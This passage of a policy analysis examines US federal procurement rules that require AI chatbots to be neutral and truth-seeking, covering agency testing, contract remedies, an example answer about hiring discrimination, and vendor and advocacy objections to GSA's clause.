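Under Vought's memo, agencies must request at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a card that describes the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that breach the principles

A vendor can supply all four without running a neutrality test, although model cards often include benchmark scores.

An agency can ask for more evidence if it thinks the planned use calls for it, and the memo suggests that chatbots for the public might. This evidence can include system prompts, content filters, training steps that affect factual accuracy, and the methods and results of bias tests. Vought's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, so a vendor could submit results from a test like Anthropic's Paired Prompts. The memo also mentions benchmark scores for honesty and accuracy.

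Vought doesn't require any particular test or set a pass mark. Any Paired Prompts score, however low, would count as evidence, and each agency would decide whether the evidence was good enough. Agencies can therefore adapt their standards to the task. Vought notes, for example, that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. But two agencies could also reach different decisions about the same model from the same scores.

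The Department of Energy is more demanding. Its contracting staff should set minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance in each solicitation, and require bias testing and a plan to reduce bias. A contract could therefore include a pass mark for accuracy but none for neutrality. Contractors must run prompt-pair tests where feasible and check every year that their systems still comply.

GSA's final clause lets the government run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and anything else it chooses. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The clause therefore still treats bias and untruthfulness as separate faults, though it no longer includes an explicit duty of neutrality.

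### What happens after a breach

The executive order calls for contracts that give a vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then terminates the contract because the vendor still hasn't complied, the vendor pays for removing the system. The Department of Energy can also withhold payment, suspend parts of the system and record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations, which other agencies may consult.

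GSA's final clause is stricter in some ways and more lenient in others. The government can suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours, but the clause caps their liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order.

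A larger risk may come from the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages against companies that knowingly overcharge or mislead the government. The budget office told agencies to describe the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". The law firm Baker Botts warns in *GSA's New AI Clause*, its analysis of the March draft, that every invoice from a noncompliant vendor could become a separate false claim. The firm also notes that courts don't accept the label "material" as proof that a requirement is material. It would be especially hard to prove that a vendor knowingly breached an undefined neutrality standard.

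### A prompt on which the duties could conflict

Suppose a user of a federal chatbot asks, "Do US employers discriminate against Black job applicants?" Researchers have studied this many times by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The chatbot might answer:

> Yes. When researchers send employers matching applications, those with typically Black names get fewer replies on average. The gap is large at some companies and close to zero at others. It is unclear how much of it comes from conscious prejudice.

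The answer meets the truth-seeking principle because it reports the main finding and says what remains uncertain. Its neutrality is harder to judge because the executive order describes DEI in AI as including the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official who read this literally could object to the answer's last sentence, which implies that some of the prejudice may be unconscious.

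The better reading is that the answer complies. Reporting a measured result isn't manipulation, and the developer hasn't encoded a partisan judgment. The same passage of the order also condemns suppressing "factual information about race or sex", and leaving out the studies would do that.

The Energy Department's wording creates a more direct conflict. By default, a model's answers must not "promote or disadvantage" any viewpoint, and the clause makes no exception for viewpoints that the evidence contradicts. The chatbot's answer disadvantages the view that employers treat all applicants alike. A vendor could avoid this by having the chatbot reply that some people see discrimination and others don't, but that would misreport the evidence and breach the duty of truth-seeking. A sensible contracting officer wouldn't read the clause so literally, but the vendor can't count on that when its payment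 depends on the officer's interpretation.

The order, the memo and the Energy Department's clause all list truth-seeking first, but none of them ranks it above neutrality. GSA's final clause comes closest to a ranking, because it states truth-seeking, but not neutrality, as a duty for the contractor. The answer about employers also shouldn't count as "unsolicited" ideological content, since the user asked about discrimination. But the government could suspend the model if an official disagreed.

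If the chatbot had added that employers should therefore adopt diversity programmes, it would have made a value judgment the user hadn't asked for. The neutrality duty could reasonably prohibit that, and the truth-seeking duty wouldn't cover it. Agencies could remove most of the conflict between the two duties by stating that accurately reporting well-supported findings doesn't count as favouring a viewpoint.

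### The government's case

The executive order's main argument is that ideology makes AI unreliable, so neutrality protects accuracy. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The example supports the argument well because the developer's aims led to historically false pictures.

Another example is a chatbot that told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. A fact-check would not have caught this answer because it is a moral judgment, which is a reason to require neutrality as well as truth-seeking. OpenAI evidently agrees that the answer is bad, since its Model Spec marks a similar one as a violation.

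The order also distinguishes buying AI from regulating it. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" private models but is obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This is a reasonable position for a government that serves people of every party. A benefits office, for example, should not give applicants a chatbot that campaigns for one side. The order also tells the budget office not to be too prescriptive, which helps explain why the memo leaves so much to each agency.

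The order's ban on partisan judgments applies equally to left and right, but every ideology it names is one that US conservatives oppose. At the signing, Trump said that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Critics therefore have some reason to doubt that officials will look as hard for a right-wing slant as for a left-wing one.

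### Objections and what GSA changed

Many vendors sell products built on another company's model and can't retrain it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, told GSA that such vendors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The data company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. BSA, a software industry group, said the principles were infeasible to put into practice.

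Baker Botts found a further conflict in the March draft, which barred models from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. Vendors often have a model refuse when it can't answer reliably, so removing those refusals could make its answers less truthful. The firm also objected that the government could keep its tests secret and suspend a model without showing the vendor the results. Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but a vendor that never sees its results can't correct its model or challenge a mistake.

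GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and the final clause addresses several of the complaints. GSA dropped the ban on partisan judgments, capped removal costs, and limited the clause to AI that the government is buying, so it no longer covers tools that contractors use only internally. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the changes. She said they showed how "unworkable" the requirement was, but that GSA could only do so much while the executive order remained in force.

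GSA removed the list of principles, but the clause still lets the agency ask contractors for documents and testing methods related to them. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use the phrase to reject content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another rights group, thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, but warns that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even the requirement for accuracy and objectivity broadly.

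GSA could answer much of this criticism by publishing examples of answers that pass and fail, including left-leaning and right-leaning failures, while keeping the test prompts private. Vendors would then know the standard they had to meet, and outsiders could check whether officials applied it to both sides.
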